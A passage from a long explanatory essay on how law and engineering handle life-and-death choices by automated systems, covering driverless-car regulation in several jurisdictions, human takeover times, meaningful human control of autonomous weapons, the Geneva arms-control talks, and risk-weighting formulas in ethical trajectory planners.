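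The draft also requires a car to stay where it is after a collision unless a road safety agent directs it to move. The Alliance objects that an agent may take a long time to arrive in some parts of the country. The rule protects someone lying under the car but could delay an ambulance stuck behind it. The choice is defensible because a car that has just hit something may be unable to detect what is beneath it.

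### The competent and careful driver

The UN draft requires an automated driving system to be at least as safe as a "competent and careful human driver". This sets a higher standard than the average driver would, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. The competent and careful driver is hypothetical, so nobody can look up how often such a driver crashes.

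Carmakers and consumer advocates usually disagree about regulation, but they make the same criticism of the draft. The Alliance objects that it neither defines the baseline nor explains how a manufacturer would show that its vehicles meet it. Consumer Reports (2026), an American consumer organisation, calls the comparison "foundational as a general concept" but insufficient without objective criteria. In its 2024 survey of 2,130 American adults, only 3% wanted looser safety standards for driverless vehicles than for ordinary ones, while 68% wanted stricter standards and may not be satisfied with a vehicle that only matches a good human driver.

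Guidance proposed to accompany the UN rules does little to narrow the standard. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* summarises an amendment that treats the driver as a "general concept". Manufacturers should explain how they apply it, taking national differences into account. They may compare their system with data on real drivers or with a description of good driving, with no presumption that either method is better. Turning the concept into a test is a large, separate problem.

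EU law relies less on the careful driver as a standard. Manufacturers set their own criteria for acceptable risk, but must take account of accident data, the state of the art and the performance of "competently and carefully driven manual vehicles", where such information exists. The regulation defines unreasonable risk as an overall level of risk to occupants and other road users that is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable service.

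The definition refers to "overall" risk, which can fall even while the risk to some road users rises. Suppose that human drivers in a city seriously injure 100 people a year, 60 of them in cars and 40 on foot or on bicycles. Driverless cars take over the same journeys and seriously injure 20 people in cars and 50 outside them. The total falls from 100 to 70, but injuries to pedestrians and cyclists rise by a quarter. The clause on people outside the car might apply if the manufacturer had made its passengers safer by putting those people at greater risk. It would be much harder to apply if the software were better at detecting cars than bicycles.

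Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 sets a similar standard with an extra condition. It requires the government to publish a Statement of Safety Principles, which officials will use to judge whether a vehicle can drive itself safely and legally. The principles must aim for safety at least equal to that of "careful and competent human drivers", and also for British roads to be safer overall than they would be without the vehicles. The government asked for evidence on what the statement should contain in June 2025, and planned to have the whole scheme running in the second half of 2027. The Act contains no rule on dilemma cases, so the statement is the natural place for one.

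British law is more flexible than the EU's about traffic rules. In Britain, a vehicle drives "legally" if it has an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction, whereas the EU's Annex II requires compliance. A car that crosses a solid line once in a million miles to avoid a head-on crash would more easily count as driving legally under the British wording.

None of these versions of the careful driver can resolve a dilemma. The standard works when good drivers would mostly do the same thing, such as slowing down beside a school. With a second left and people on both sides, they would make different choices, and some would in effect be guessing, as Sütfeld and colleagues' hurried drivers seem to have done. Kohler's driver could be competent and careful and still steer either way. If the law requires only that a car do as well as such a driver, the manufacturer may choose either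 outcome.

### American rules and a Japanese answer

The United States had no federal regulation specifically for automated driving when Sidley reviewed the UN draft in March 2026, and the firm thought the country "almost certainly" would not copy the UN text into its own law. Federal vehicle standards must be objective so that manufacturers can test their own vehicles and certify the results. A duty to drive like a careful person does not meet that requirement, nor does a duty to obey traffic laws, which vary by state and often call for judgement.

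NHTSA said in July 2026 that it was accelerating work on federal performance standards for automated vehicles. It is also updating its voluntary guidance and will take comments until July 2027. GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists the chapters under consideration, which include safety cases (structured arguments, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use), behaviour after a crash and compliance with the laws of several jurisdictions. None of the listed chapters is about how to divide unavoidable harm.

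Performance standards could cover some of these choices. A tester can measure how far a car stays from a cyclist, or whether it brakes as hard for a small dummy as for a large one. An objective test for whether a car has sacrificed someone would be difficult to write, because the answer depends partly on what else the car could have done.

*Guidelines for the Disciplined Deployment of Level 4 Automated Driving Vehicles*, from the Japanese traffic safety association IATSS, goes further into dilemma cases than any of these rules. It considers a person who dashes in front of a driverless car. The car can brake and hit that person, swerve into a wall and endanger its passenger, or swerve onto the pavement and endanger a bystander. The guidelines give priority to the passenger and the bystander because neither took the risk that the person who ran into the road did. Under the guidelines, the system's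 creator should not be criminally responsible if that person dies.

This resembles Kauppinen and Kamm's view that people who create a danger should bear more of it. Applied to the cyclists, it means the car should brake. It also gives a passenger priority over somebody outside the car, which looks like a breach of the EU's clause. A defender could reply that the passenger has priority because they didn't cause the danger, not because they are inside the car. That reply depends on the car being able to identify who was at fault. A four-year-old who runs after a ball creates the danger in the same physical sense as a drunk adult, but few people would want the law to treat them the same way.

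### Should the law decide dilemma cases?

The legal scholar Lando Kirchmair argues that the German act does too little. Article 2 of the European Convention on Human Rights obliges the state to protect life, which includes taking reasonable precautions against dangers it knows about. Legislators now know that driverless cars will face dilemma cases and that somebody will program or train their responses. If the law doesn't cover these cases, private companies will make life-and-death decisions they have no right to make. Declining to save as many people as possible is also a choice, and people die because of it. Kirchmair would make minimising harm a prominent part of the law, possibly even where that means offsetting some people's lives against others'.

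Kirchmair also thinks that the Ethics Commission confused judging a past choice with making a rule for future ones. The commission compared its dilemma cases to one that the German jurist Hans Welzel invented in 1951. A runaway goods wagon is about to hit a crowded passenger train, and a railway official diverts it onto a siding, where it kills three workers. Welzel, like Kohler, was asking whether to blame somebody afterwards. Even if it is hard to judge the official, a legislature may still be able to write a good rule beforehand.

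This is a strong reply to rule 8, but the argument from human rights doesn't fully support Kirchmair's conclusion. The European Court of Human Rights has developed the duty to protect life case by case, and doesn't require states to ban dangerous activities such as driving. A duty to take reasonable precautions falls well short of a duty to prefer three lives to one. The German constitution may also prohibit such a preference, at least where saving the larger group means killing somebody who was not in danger.

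Lawmakers also have practical reasons to leave dilemma cases unregulated. A car can't yet estimate injuries well enough to apply a detailed rule, and a legislature that wrote one would have to rely on invented examples. A bad rule would affect every manufacturer's fleet at once, whereas different approaches could at least be compared. And if Davnall is right that braking in a straight line is almost always the least risky response, a rule would rarely change what a car does.

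These are good reasons not to write a detailed code. They are weaker reasons to say nothing about the number of people at risk, because a car that can steer will follow some policy towards a group of three and a group of one, even if that policy is to ignore the difference. EU law requires the manufacturer to describe to the approval authority how its system is specified to behave in an emergency. An official may therefore learn what the company chose, but the cyclists probably won't. Requiring companies to publish the policy would not settle which policy is right, but it would be a modest first step that lets people object before a crash.

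Publication would help less with cars whose developers never wrote a policy down. In October 2026, Japan proposed that the UN's experts consider special requirements for systems in which a single AI model handles everything from perceiving the road to choosing a manoeuvre. It cited concerns that outsiders can see little of how such a model reaches its decisions, and that investigators may struggle to find the cause of an accident. The ban on weighting personal characteristics has the same limitation. A model trained on human driving could pick up drivers' racial and age biases in yielding to pedestrians, and its manufacturer could still truthfully declare that nobody had provided for any such weighting.

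## Which choices stay with people when seconds count

If nobody can tell what policy a model has learned, an obvious safeguard is to put a person in charge of it. That person can approve each action before the machine takes it, watch the machine and stop it when something looks wrong, or set limits beforehand, such as where it may go, how fast, and what it may never do, and then leave it to act. Military writers call these arrangements human in the loop, on the loop and out of the loop, respectively. The number of seconds left to act mostly determines which of them is possible.

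### How long a person needs

Somebody who has let the car drive needs longer to react than the driver who braked after 0.65 or 1.5 seconds, who was already watching the road. In 2019, Bo Zhang, Joost de Winter and colleagues combined 129 studies of drivers taking back control from automated cars and found that they took about 2.7 seconds on average. Drivers holding a phone or tablet took longer. At 50 km/h a car covers 38 metres in 2.7 seconds, so it would hit the pedestrian 20 metres ahead well before the average driver took over.

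Most of those drivers were responding to an urgent warning. In a 2017 simulator study, Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton asked 26 drivers to take over when nothing was wrong. The median time to take over was 4.6 seconds for drivers who had been watching the road and 6.1 seconds for drivers who had been doing another task. The slowest took nearly 26 seconds.

Drivers can also take back the wheel before they are ready to drive well. Natasha Merat and colleagues found in 2014 that drivers' steering took 35 to 40 seconds to settle after a handover. When Christian Gold and colleagues gave drivers either five or seven seconds' warning of an obstacle, those with five seconds reacted sooner but generally drove worse.

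Regulators seem to have accepted this. Under the UN's rules for systems that keep a car in its motorway lane, in force since 2021, a driver asked to take over because of roadworks or bad weather normally has at least ten seconds to respond before the car starts bringing itself to a stop. At 130 km/h, the car travels 361 metres in that time. If a crash is imminent in the meantime, the system has to brake or swerve by itself.

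| The person's role | What the person has to do | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Approves each action | understand the proposal and judge it | often tens of seconds or more |
| Supervises, watching closely | notice the danger and brake | about 0.65 to 1.5 s |
| Supervises, doing something else | look up, grasp the situation, take over | about 2.7 s on average, up to 40 s to steer steadily |
| Sets limits beforehand | nothing during the emergency | none |

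A person can realistically approve a system's decision in advance when the decision can wait, as when a doctor has a few minutes to check which patient the software would put on a ventilator. There is no time for approval when a car is about to hit somebody. Supervising a car on the road is barely possible, and only if the supervisor is paying attention.

### What a hurried check is worth

In March 2018 an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car's sensors had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact, but the software kept reclassifying her. The safety driver, whom Uber employed to watch the road and intervene, was looking down until about a second before the crash. An attentive driver would have had time to stop. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged the safety driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment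 in 2023.

She was at fault, but the job makes that kind of fault likely. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out in 1983 that people are bad at monitoring a machine that rarely goes wrong, and that they lose the skills they need when it does. A supervisor is therefore likely to get worse as the car becomes more reliable. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone" because they take the blame for a system they barely controlled.

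People who have to approve a machine's advice at least get to decide each time, but they decide less well when they have less time. In an experiment by the psychologists Monica Tatasciore and Shayne Loft, people had either 25 or 12 seconds to judge advice from an automated system that was sometimes wrong. They caught fewer of its errors when they had 12 seconds.

A human check can even do harm, because people also reject good advice. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, 10 of them wrong. A hurried checker catches 5 of the wrong ones but also rejects 6 of the 90 right ones. That leaves 11 mistakes, one more than if nobody had checked. A better checker would reduce the total, but an organisation doesn't know whether its human check is helping unless it measures both how often checkers accept wrong recommendations and how often they reject right ones.

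A person can be formally in charge of an autonomous system yet have almost no control over what it does. Someone who approves a proposal in a few seconds, sees only what the software shows, and would have to explain any refusal to an impatient superior exercises little judgement of their own. The people who chose a self-driving car's top speed and the streets it may use probably have more control over whether it hits a pedestrian than anyone sitting inside it.

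### Meaningful human control

Weapons are the hardest case because the harm is deliberate and the enemy tries to leave as little time as possible. The British campaign group Article 36 popularised the phrase "meaningful human control" in 2013 to argue that having a person press a button whenever a light comes on is not enough. Many governments have since adopted the phrase or a similar one, partly because they can do so without agreeing on what it means.

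Two well-known accounts attempt to define meaningful human control. In 2015, the defence analysts Michael Horowitz and Paul Scharre proposed that people should make informed, conscious decisions about using a weapon, and should know enough about the target, the weapon and the circumstances to judge whether the attack is lawful. They also proposed that designers should test the weapon and commanders should train people to control it. The philosophers Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven gave a more abstract account in 2018. The system's behaviour must respond to the relevant human reasons and to the facts around it, which they call tracking. It must also be possible to trace the outcome to at least one person who understood what the system could do and their own responsibility for it.

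Neither account requires a person to approve every shot. A naval officer who knows a defensive gun well and switches it on for an hour, in an empty stretch of sea, against incoming missiles only, arguably has meaningful control even though the gun fires without approval for each shot. An officer who has a few seconds to approve each of a stream of unfamiliar targets arguably lacks it. This is sensible, but it makes a requirement for meaningful control hard to enforce, because an inspector can check for an approve button more easily than whether anybody understands what they are approving.

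### When the attack is faster than the approval

Governments that want autonomous weapons usually start with defence. A missile that comes over the horizon 20 km from a ship reaches it in 67 seconds at 300 metres a second, and in 22 seconds at 900 metres a second. Twenty-two seconds is less than Tatasciore and Loft's slower group had for one piece of advice. If twenty of the slower missiles arrive together, an officer who must approve each response has about three seconds per missile, and insisting on that approval could mean losing the ship.

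The U.S. Defense Department's 2023 directive on autonomy in weapons requires "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also normally requires a senior review before anyone develops or fields an autonomous weapon, but supervised systems are exempt from that review if they defend bases or crewed ships against attacks too fast or too numerous for people to handle.

Even then, supervision doesn't always work. In March 2003 an American Patriot battery mistook a British Tornado jet for a missile and shot it down, killing both crew members. A British inquiry found that the operators had about a minute to decide and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

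Critics of the argument from speed usually reply that people choose the speed. This doesn't help the ship's captain, who can't slow the missile down, but it is more persuasive about the states that buy the missiles. Each state gains by being a little faster than its rivals, and all end up with less time to think. Similarly, Johanna and the other passengers each chose the selfish setting and made one another less safe. An agreed limit could leave all the states better off, if they could trust each other to keep it.

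The reply is strongest when applied to attackers. The case for automatic defence concerns missiles, which are easy to recognise and have no one inside. It lends little support to a machine that hunts for people in an attack whose date its own commander chose.

### A thousand targets in a day

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on 28 February 2026. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, Newsweek, 2026) reports that more than 1,000 targets were hit within 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, a command and intelligence platform that runs on Palantir's software. A strike that day on a girls' elementary school in Minab killed 156 civilians, including 120 children.

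Maven helps people choose targets but does not attack them itself, so it is not an autonomous weapon in the sense used here. EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026) reports that David Petraeus, a retired American general, believes a human made the final decision at Minab. If he is right, the strike is evidence about human approval at high speed.

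A thousand targets a day is one every 86 seconds. Each review could have taken longer than that, since many people worked in parallel and planners may have prepared much of the list in advance. Twenty teams sharing the work would have had almost half an hour for each target. Nobody outside the military knows how long reviews actually took. Steven Feldstein, a former American official whom O'Connor interviewed, calls the window for review "exceedingly small" and thinks it makes meaningful human control increasingly difficult.

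The Pentagon had not released its findings by late November, so the account of what went wrong comes from officials who spoke to reporters. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises Bloomberg's version. The school stood on land that had once belonged to an Iranian military compound, and American databases still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility. For years, satellite images had shown dividing walls, separate entrances and a playground. Some analysts had noticed, but the main targeting database was never corrected. The officials also blamed compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI. Despite its headline, IBTimes UK's *Pentagon Blames AI System for Deadly US Strike* (2026) adds that cuts to the staff who work on preventing civilian harm reportedly contributed. Palantir denies that its software was at fault.

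Software can work exactly as designed and still pass along an old mistake faster than anyone can catch it. More time might not have helped, because an officer who studied the database entry for an hour would still have read that the site was military. The officer would have had to spend that time on something else, such as looking at a recent photograph or asking the analysts who had seen the playground.

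It is hard to see why there was no time for that. Some targets in the opening hours of a war can move, and attackers value surprise. But the school had been there for years and the military could have checked it the previous month, so in this case the speed was a choice. Feldstein thinks leaders have confused the pace of strikes with progress towards victory, and the war was still going on nine months and many thousands of strikes later.

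People without such tools make terrible mistakes too. In 1988 the crew of the American warship *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner about seven minutes after it took off, killing all 290 people on board, and investigators blamed human error. Larry Lewis, who has advised the American government on reducing civilian harm, told Newsweek that who decides matters less than "whether anyone checks the answer afterwards". Such checks can help prevent mistakes in later strikes, but they come too late for people already hit.

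### Half past three in Geneva

Diplomats have discussed rules for autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the UN Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, which has 128 member states. Its review conference ended on 21 November 2026 without a mandate to negotiate a treaty. Instead, a group of government experts will spend 2027 and 2028 drafting an "instrument", and states will decide only afterwards whether it will be binding, according to JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026).

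Seven countries, including Austria, Brazil and Mexico, had proposed negotiating a binding protocol, and campaigners counted 98 states that supported a binding instrument or were open to one. But the convention works by consensus, so one objection can block a decision. The United States preferred voluntary norms, and Russia argued that the existing laws of war already cover autonomous weapons.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes the final night. Løvold's newsletter belongs to Lex International, which campaigns for a treaty. At about 2 a.m., the draft still included a call for states to "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases. By 3:30, "negotiate" had become "elaborate" and the mention of prohibitions had been removed.

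ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the result a "significant achievement" but admitted that the glass could be half full or half empty. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted the lack of a clear and immediate mandate. Half empty seems more accurate, since any single state can still prevent the finished text from becoming law. Løvold thinks that governments that want binding rules will now have to make them elsewhere. They could do so without a consensus rule, but the countries that build the most advanced weapons probably wouldn't take part.

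### Should some choices be off limits?

Since 2021, the ICRC has proposed that states ban autonomous weapons that target people or have effects their users can't sufficiently predict. Other autonomous weapons, including the naval gun, would remain legal, with limits on their targets and on where and for how long they operate. In a joint appeal in August 2026, the ICRC's president and the UN secretary-general called machines targeting humans a "moral red line", according to The Brussels Times' *UN and ICRC issue an urgent appeal on autonomous weapons* (2026).

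One argument for the ban is that a machine violates people's dignity when it selects and kills them without any person having considered whether they should die. Opponents answer that artillery also kills people nobody has looked at, and that a rushed click on a screen does little for the victim's dignity. But the idea that some killing is too indiscriminate to leave to a device is not new, since most states have banned anti-personnel landmines, which also kill whoever comes along.

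Another argument appears in the title of Stanciuc (2026), *‘You cannot hold a machine accountable’*. A court cannot try a drone, but it can try the commander who launched it, and under Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's account there should always be such a person. If the drone does something the commander could not have foreseen, however, the court would have to excuse the commander or punish someone for bad luck.

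The main argument against a ban is that machines may come to make fewer mistakes than soldiers. The roboticist Ronald Arkin argues that a robot has no fear or anger and needn't shoot first to protect itself. If a machine could tell fighters from civilians more reliably than a frightened young soldier can, banning it would lead to more civilian deaths. This argument deserves to be taken seriously, but it depends on evidence from real combat, which armies rarely publish. Minab also shows that recognizing targets accurately is of little use if the target list is wrong.

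A ban would also be hard to verify. The only difference between a drone that waits for approval and one that doesn't may be a software setting, which the owner could change on the first day of a war.

The harm done by banning a machine from making a choice depends a good deal on what it does instead. A drone that may not select a human target can hold its fire, which is tolerable in most situations. A ship's gun that holds its fire may let the crew die, which is why the ICRC's proposal would not ban it. A car with a pedestrian in front and cyclists alongside cannot avoid the choice. If lawmakers order it always to brake in its lane, they have chosen to endanger the pedestrian rather than the cyclists.

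## Turning a norm into a vehicle's movements

An engineer can program an order to brake in the lane almost word for word, but most norms are harder to program. EU law forbids a driverless car to put its passengers' safety before that of people outside. The software, however, chooses among many paths that may differ by only a few centimetres or a few km/h, and the law doesn't specify which of them break the rule. Engineers have to turn the law's wording into a calculation that the car can complete several times a second.

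### A number for each person

The usual starting point is risk. For each path the car could take, and each person who might be hurt, the software multiplies two numbers:

risk = probability of a collision × severity of the harm

Severity runs from 0 for no injury to 1 for the worst injury. If a vehicle on a given path has a 0.2% chance of hitting a cyclist, and the severity would be 0.8, the cyclist's risk is 0.002 × 0.8 = 0.0016.

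*An Ethical Trajectory Planning Algorithm for Autonomous Vehicles* (Geisslinger, Poszler and Lienkamp, 2022), published in *Nature Machine Intelligence* in 2023, describes probably the best-known planner built on this formula. A neural network predicts each road user's position over the next few moments as a bell-shaped probability distribution centered on the most likely position. The more of that distribution the car's planned position covers, the higher the probability of a collision.

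Severity depends largely on how abruptly the crash changes a person's speed. If A and B collide, A's speed changes by

Δv = m_B ÷ (m_A + m_B) × √(v_A² + v_B² − 2 × v_A × v_B × cos α)

where m is mass, v is speed and α is the angle between their directions. Suppose a 1,500 kg car doing 50 km/h runs into the back of a cyclist doing 15 km/h, who weighs 90 kg with the bicycle. The cyclist's speed changes by 33 km/h and the car's by 2 km/h. The same collision therefore gives the two people in it very different risks.

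Geisslinger and colleagues convert the change of speed into severity, meaning the probability of a serious injury. To do this, they fitted two S-shaped curves to American crash records, one for people in vehicles and one for people on foot or on bicycles. The curves leave out age and sex, so they follow the strict reading of the ban on weighting personal characteristics.

### Two ways past a cyclist

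A driverless car carrying one passenger comes up behind a cyclist on a narrow road with a stone wall along the far side. Path A passes close to the cyclist. Path B swings wide and comes near the wall. The risks below are made up and far too high for ordinary overtaking, but the arithmetic is the same for smaller risks.

| | Path A (close) | Path B (wide) |
|---|---|---|
| Cyclist's risk | 0.0016 | 0.0004 |
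| Passenger's risk | 0.00006 | 0.0010 |
| Total risk | 0.00166 | 0.0014 |
| Greatest individual risk | 0.0016 | 0.0010 |
| Inequality (difference between the two) | 0.00154 | 0.0006 |
| Total, counting the passenger three times | 0.00178 | 0.0034 |

Path B has the lower total risk, the lower greatest risk and the smaller inequality, so three principles that can easily conflict all favour it. But if the carmaker counts the passenger's risk three times, the car will choose path A. Any weight above about 1.28 times the cyclist's would have the same result. A bystander could not detect such a weight, because the fleet's cars would only pass cyclists slightly closer, every day, wherever they drove.

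The result also depends on whose risk is counted. If the danger on path B were an oncoming car instead of a wall, its driver might also bear a risk of 0.0010. The total for B would rise to 0.0024, and the vehicle would choose path A if everyone's risk counted equally.

A planner can also reject any path that puts someone's risk above a set maximum. With a maximum of 0.0012, it rejects path A before scoring, so the weight given to the passenger no longer matters. With a maximum of 0.0005, it rejects both paths and the car stays behind the cyclist.

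Staying behind is the safest choice, so a planner that scored only risk would hardly ever overtake. Suppose that waiting adds 20 seconds and leaves a total risk of 0.0001. The car will take path B only if its software treats each second of delay as at least as bad as a 0.000065 risk of serious injury. At that rate it would accept one serious injury for every 4.3 hours of travel time saved. No carmaker could defend that, so with risks this high the car should wait. If every risk were a thousand times smaller, the rate would be one serious injury per 4,300 hours, and people could reasonably disagree about whether to accept it. Any planner that sometimes overtakes contains such a rate, and answering Russell and colleagues' question requires specifying it.

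### The Munich planner

Geisslinger and colleagues' planner combines such scores in a loop that runs ten times a second.

1. It generates a set of possible paths for the next two seconds and estimates every road user's risk on each. The risk changes along a path, so it uses the highest value.
2. It sorts the paths into four levels: physically impossible, leading to a collision, above the maximum acceptable risk, and valid.
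3. It scores the paths in the best level that contains any. Valid paths get a score for risk plus scores for comfort and progress. If no path is valid, only risk counts.
4. The car sets off along the path with the lowest score, and the loop starts again.

The risk score is a weighted sum of four terms:

J_risk = w_B × J_B + w_E × J_E + w_M × J_M − w_B × J_R

- J_B is the average risk of all the road users the car has detected. Used alone, it would accept a very high risk for one person if that lowered the average.
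- J_E is the average difference in risk between pairs of road users. Used alone, it would prefer certain death for two people to a slight risk for one of them, because the deaths are equal.
- J_M is the severity of the worst injury the path could cause, however unlikely, raised to a power that brings it into line with the other terms. Used alone, it would choose a certain injury of severity 0.6 over a one-in-a-million chance of 0.7.
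- J_R is a discount for people who are responsible for the danger, which makes their risk count for less.

J_M is not the same as the greatest individual risk in the cyclist example, which takes probability into account.

To calculate the discount, the software gives each road user a responsibility score between 0 and just under 1. It works out the area a person could reach without breaking traffic law, and counts that person as responsible if the collision would happen outside it. A driver who would run into the vehicle ahead also bears some responsibility, and every motor vehicle is assigned a little because of its mass. Geisslinger and colleagues hope this will discourage pedestrians who know that driverless cars will stop from stepping in front of them.

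The discount should give a reckless person's risk less weight without ever rewarding the car for endangering them. The formulas in the 2022 preprint don't guarantee this, because J_B divides the risks by the number of road users and J_R doesn't. If there are four road users and one has a responsibility score of 0.5, J_B adds a quarter of that person's risk to the sum and J_R subtracts half of it. Together, these two terms would give a better score to a path that put the person in more danger. A later version fixes this by dividing both terms by the same number. An ethics commission could have approved the principle without noticing the missing division.

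### Two thousand simulated scenarios

Geisslinger and colleagues compared their planner with a selfish one, which minimised only the car's own risk, and a standard one that ignored risk. They ran all three through 2,000 scenarios from CommonRoad, a public library. Some scenarios reproduce recorded traffic, and others were written to be dangerous. The researchers left out the responsibility principle, because the simulated road users followed fixed courses and couldn't react to the car, and weighted the other principles equally.

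Among the 100 highest risks each planner produced, the ethical planner exposed pedestrians and cyclists to much less risk than the selfish one did, while the risk to the car's occupants was similar under both. The standard planner was the worst for everybody. In the crashes that occurred, however, the ethical and selfish planners caused about the same harm to other road users.

Geisslinger later reran the scenarios with weights from an online survey in which 247 people answered nine questions about dividing risk. The average weights were 53% for total risk, 35% for the worst injury and 12% for equality. The table shows the total severity of the injuries in all the simulated crashes.

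| Planner | In the car | On foot or bicycle | In other vehicles | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Survey weights | 9.48 | 1.50 | 4.23 | 15.21 |
| Selfish | 8.97 | 3.41 | 3.16 | 15.54 |
| Total risk only | 9.32 | 1.58 | 4.00 | 14.90 |
| Equality only | 14.74 | 0.89 | 4.61 | 20.24 |
| Worst injury only | 16.26 | 5.10 | 6.55 | 27.91 |
| No risk terms | 12.30 | 7.75 | 8.63 | 28.68 |

Compared with the selfish planner, the one with the survey weights did less than half as much harm to pedestrians and cyclists, but total harm fell by only 2%. Harm to the car's occupants rose slightly, and harm to people in other vehicles rose by a third. So the planner mainly shifted harm from pedestrians and cyclists to people in vehicles. That is defensible, and EU law requires carmakers to consider vulnerability, but it does little to make the roads safer overall.

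Minimising total risk alone did nearly as well for pedestrians and cyclists and slightly better overall, so the other principles contributed little here. Using the worst-injury term alone harmed every group more than selfishness did, presumably because the term doesn't account for how likely a crash is. The scenarios produced few crashes, though, so the small differences may be due to chance.

Setting a maximum acceptable risk made more difference than mixing the principles. A limit of 1 in 100,000 lowered the total harm from 15.21 to 12.00. At 1 in a million, the total rose to 12.73, probably because the simulated traffic doesn't brake for a car that slows down.

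TUM (2023), the Munich university where the researchers worked, announced the planner as the first ethical algorithm to distribute risk fairly instead of choosing who gets hurt. All the evidence came from simulation, although Geisslinger planned to install the ethical functions on a converted Volkswagen van. Geisslinger and colleagues did not set the weights or the maximum risk, which they think social consensus should determine.

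Kirchmair and Paulo soon objected to the planner in *Taking ethics seriously in AV trajectory planning algorithms* (2023). According to *Considering Perspectives for Automated Driving Ethics* (Tolksdorf, Tejada and colleagues, 2026), they complained that it takes some principles out of context and that the principles can directly oppose each other. The second complaint isn't fatal, since the weights are meant to settle such conflicts. The first seems right about the worst-injury term. Rawls proposed giving priority to the worst-off when people design a society's basic institutions, which is very different from a rule for overtaking that disregards probability.

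### Newer planners

Tolksdorf and colleagues instead criticise Geisslinger's planner for estimating everyone's risk from the car's point of view. Suppose a driverless car overtakes through another driver's blind spot and pulls in ahead. The planner rates the manoeuvre as low-risk because the car's sensors follow the other vehicle throughout, even though the other driver doesn't know the car is there.

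Their planner makes two risk estimates for each pair of road users. One uses the car's uncertainty about where the other person will go, and the other uses that person's likely uncertainty about the car. An "egoistic" setting minimises the first estimate, an "altruistic" setting minimises the second, and a "collective" setting minimises their average. In 683 simulated scenarios, the collective setting raised the car's risk by 7.5% to 8.7% compared with the egoistic setting, and lowered every other road user's risk by 8.4% to 22.3%. The altruistic setting had the worst overall result because it put the car in a lot of danger without consistently protecting others better.

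At a merge, the car also accelerated into a narrow gap if the other drivers had a good idea of what it would do, and otherwise waited for a wider one, as considerate drivers do. But Tolksdorf and colleagues set the other drivers' uncertainty by hand, at low, moderate or high, because models that could estimate it are still at an early stage. Other people's "risk" may also have fallen partly because the car surprised them less, not because it was less likely to hit them.

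Suryana, Rahmani and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Alignment of Automated Vehicle Decisions with Human Reasons*, apply Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's idea of tracking to overtaking a cyclist. In their case, on a road with double solid lines, Tesla's software stayed behind a slow cyclist and a human driver overtook illegally. They consider four paths, three that pass the cyclist with a small, medium or large gap and one that stays behind. A policymaker wants the car to keep to its lane, a driver wants to save time, and a cyclist wants space and dislikes being followed for long. They score each path between 0 and 1 from each of these three perspectives.

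With equal weights, the path with the smallest gap ranks first and staying behind ranks last, which is odd for a method meant to respect the cyclist's reasons. The formulas may explain this. The cyclist's safety score falls by only 18% when the car comes a metre closer than the cyclist would like. The method then averages the score over the whole manoeuvre, though a cyclist would not average a close pass with the quiet seconds before it. If the close pass takes up a tenth of the time, the average drops by less than 2%.

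Suryana and colleagues also multiply the score by a "balance" factor, to penalise weights that neglect somebody. But for any given set of weights, the factor is the same for every path, so it can't change which path is chosen. They do publish the formulas and show that the ranking changes with the weights, so a reader can find these problems.

The third approach is to train a planner instead of writing one. In *Learning to Drive Ethically*, Li and Okhrin (2025) used reinforcement learning, in which software improves by trial and error. Their software receives a reward for driving well and a penalty based on Geisslinger's measure of risk. Because dangerous moments are rare in recorded traffic, the training replays them more often. They report that their system reduced ethical risk compared with other methods and still drove well.

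The training looks for the policy with the highest reward R whose expected cost C stays under a limit η. It maximises R − λ × (C − η) and raises λ whenever the cost exceeds the limit. So λ is another rate of exchange between progress and people's safety, but the training process sets it rather than a person. Because the limit applies to the cost expected over a whole drive, a policy can satisfy it while taking a large risk at one junction, provided it takes little risk elsewhere.

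### Limits and prices

Li and Okhrin's λ turns a limit into a penalty, and that difference matters in every design. Sarah Thornton, Christian Gerdes and two colleagues connected it to moral philosophy in 2017. Their controller decides how to steer by repeatedly solving an optimisation problem. A strict duty becomes a constraint that every acceptable path must satisfy, while a goal that the car may trade against others becomes a weighted penalty. Thornton's team concluded that duties alone were not enough to control a car.

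A constraint protects people better than a weight as long as some path satisfies it, because no time saved or benefit to the passenger can make up for a breach. For example, the maximum of 0.0012 ruled out path A whatever weight the passenger was given.

A strict constraint fails when no path satisfies it. When the pedestrian stepped out 12 metres ahead of a car doing 50 km/h, braking could not prevent a collision. If steering can't either, a controller with a strict ban on collisions has no solution, and it would have no command to send to the brakes when they were needed most. Engineers therefore usually let the software break a constraint for a very large penalty, which turns the constraint back into a weight. Geisslinger's four levels are an alternative, in which the software drops to a lower level only when the one above contains no paths. With either method, somebody has to decide beforehand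 what the car does when it has no acceptable choices left, as in the dilemma cases.

### Distances, rankings and exceptions

Some designs avoid adding up risks altogether. Shai Shalev-Shwartz and two colleagues at Mobileye, an Israeli company that makes driving systems, published Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) in 2017. It defines how a car must drive so that it never causes a crash, on stated assumptions about everybody else. The minimum distance to a vehicle in front is

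d = v_r × ρ + ½ × a × ρ² + (v_r + a × ρ)² ÷ (2 × b_min) − v_f² ÷ (2 × b_max)

or zero if the result is negative. The car behind travels at speed v_r and the one in front at v_f. In the worst case, the front vehicle suddenly brakes at b_max, while the car behind accelerates at a during its response time ρ and then brakes at only b_min.

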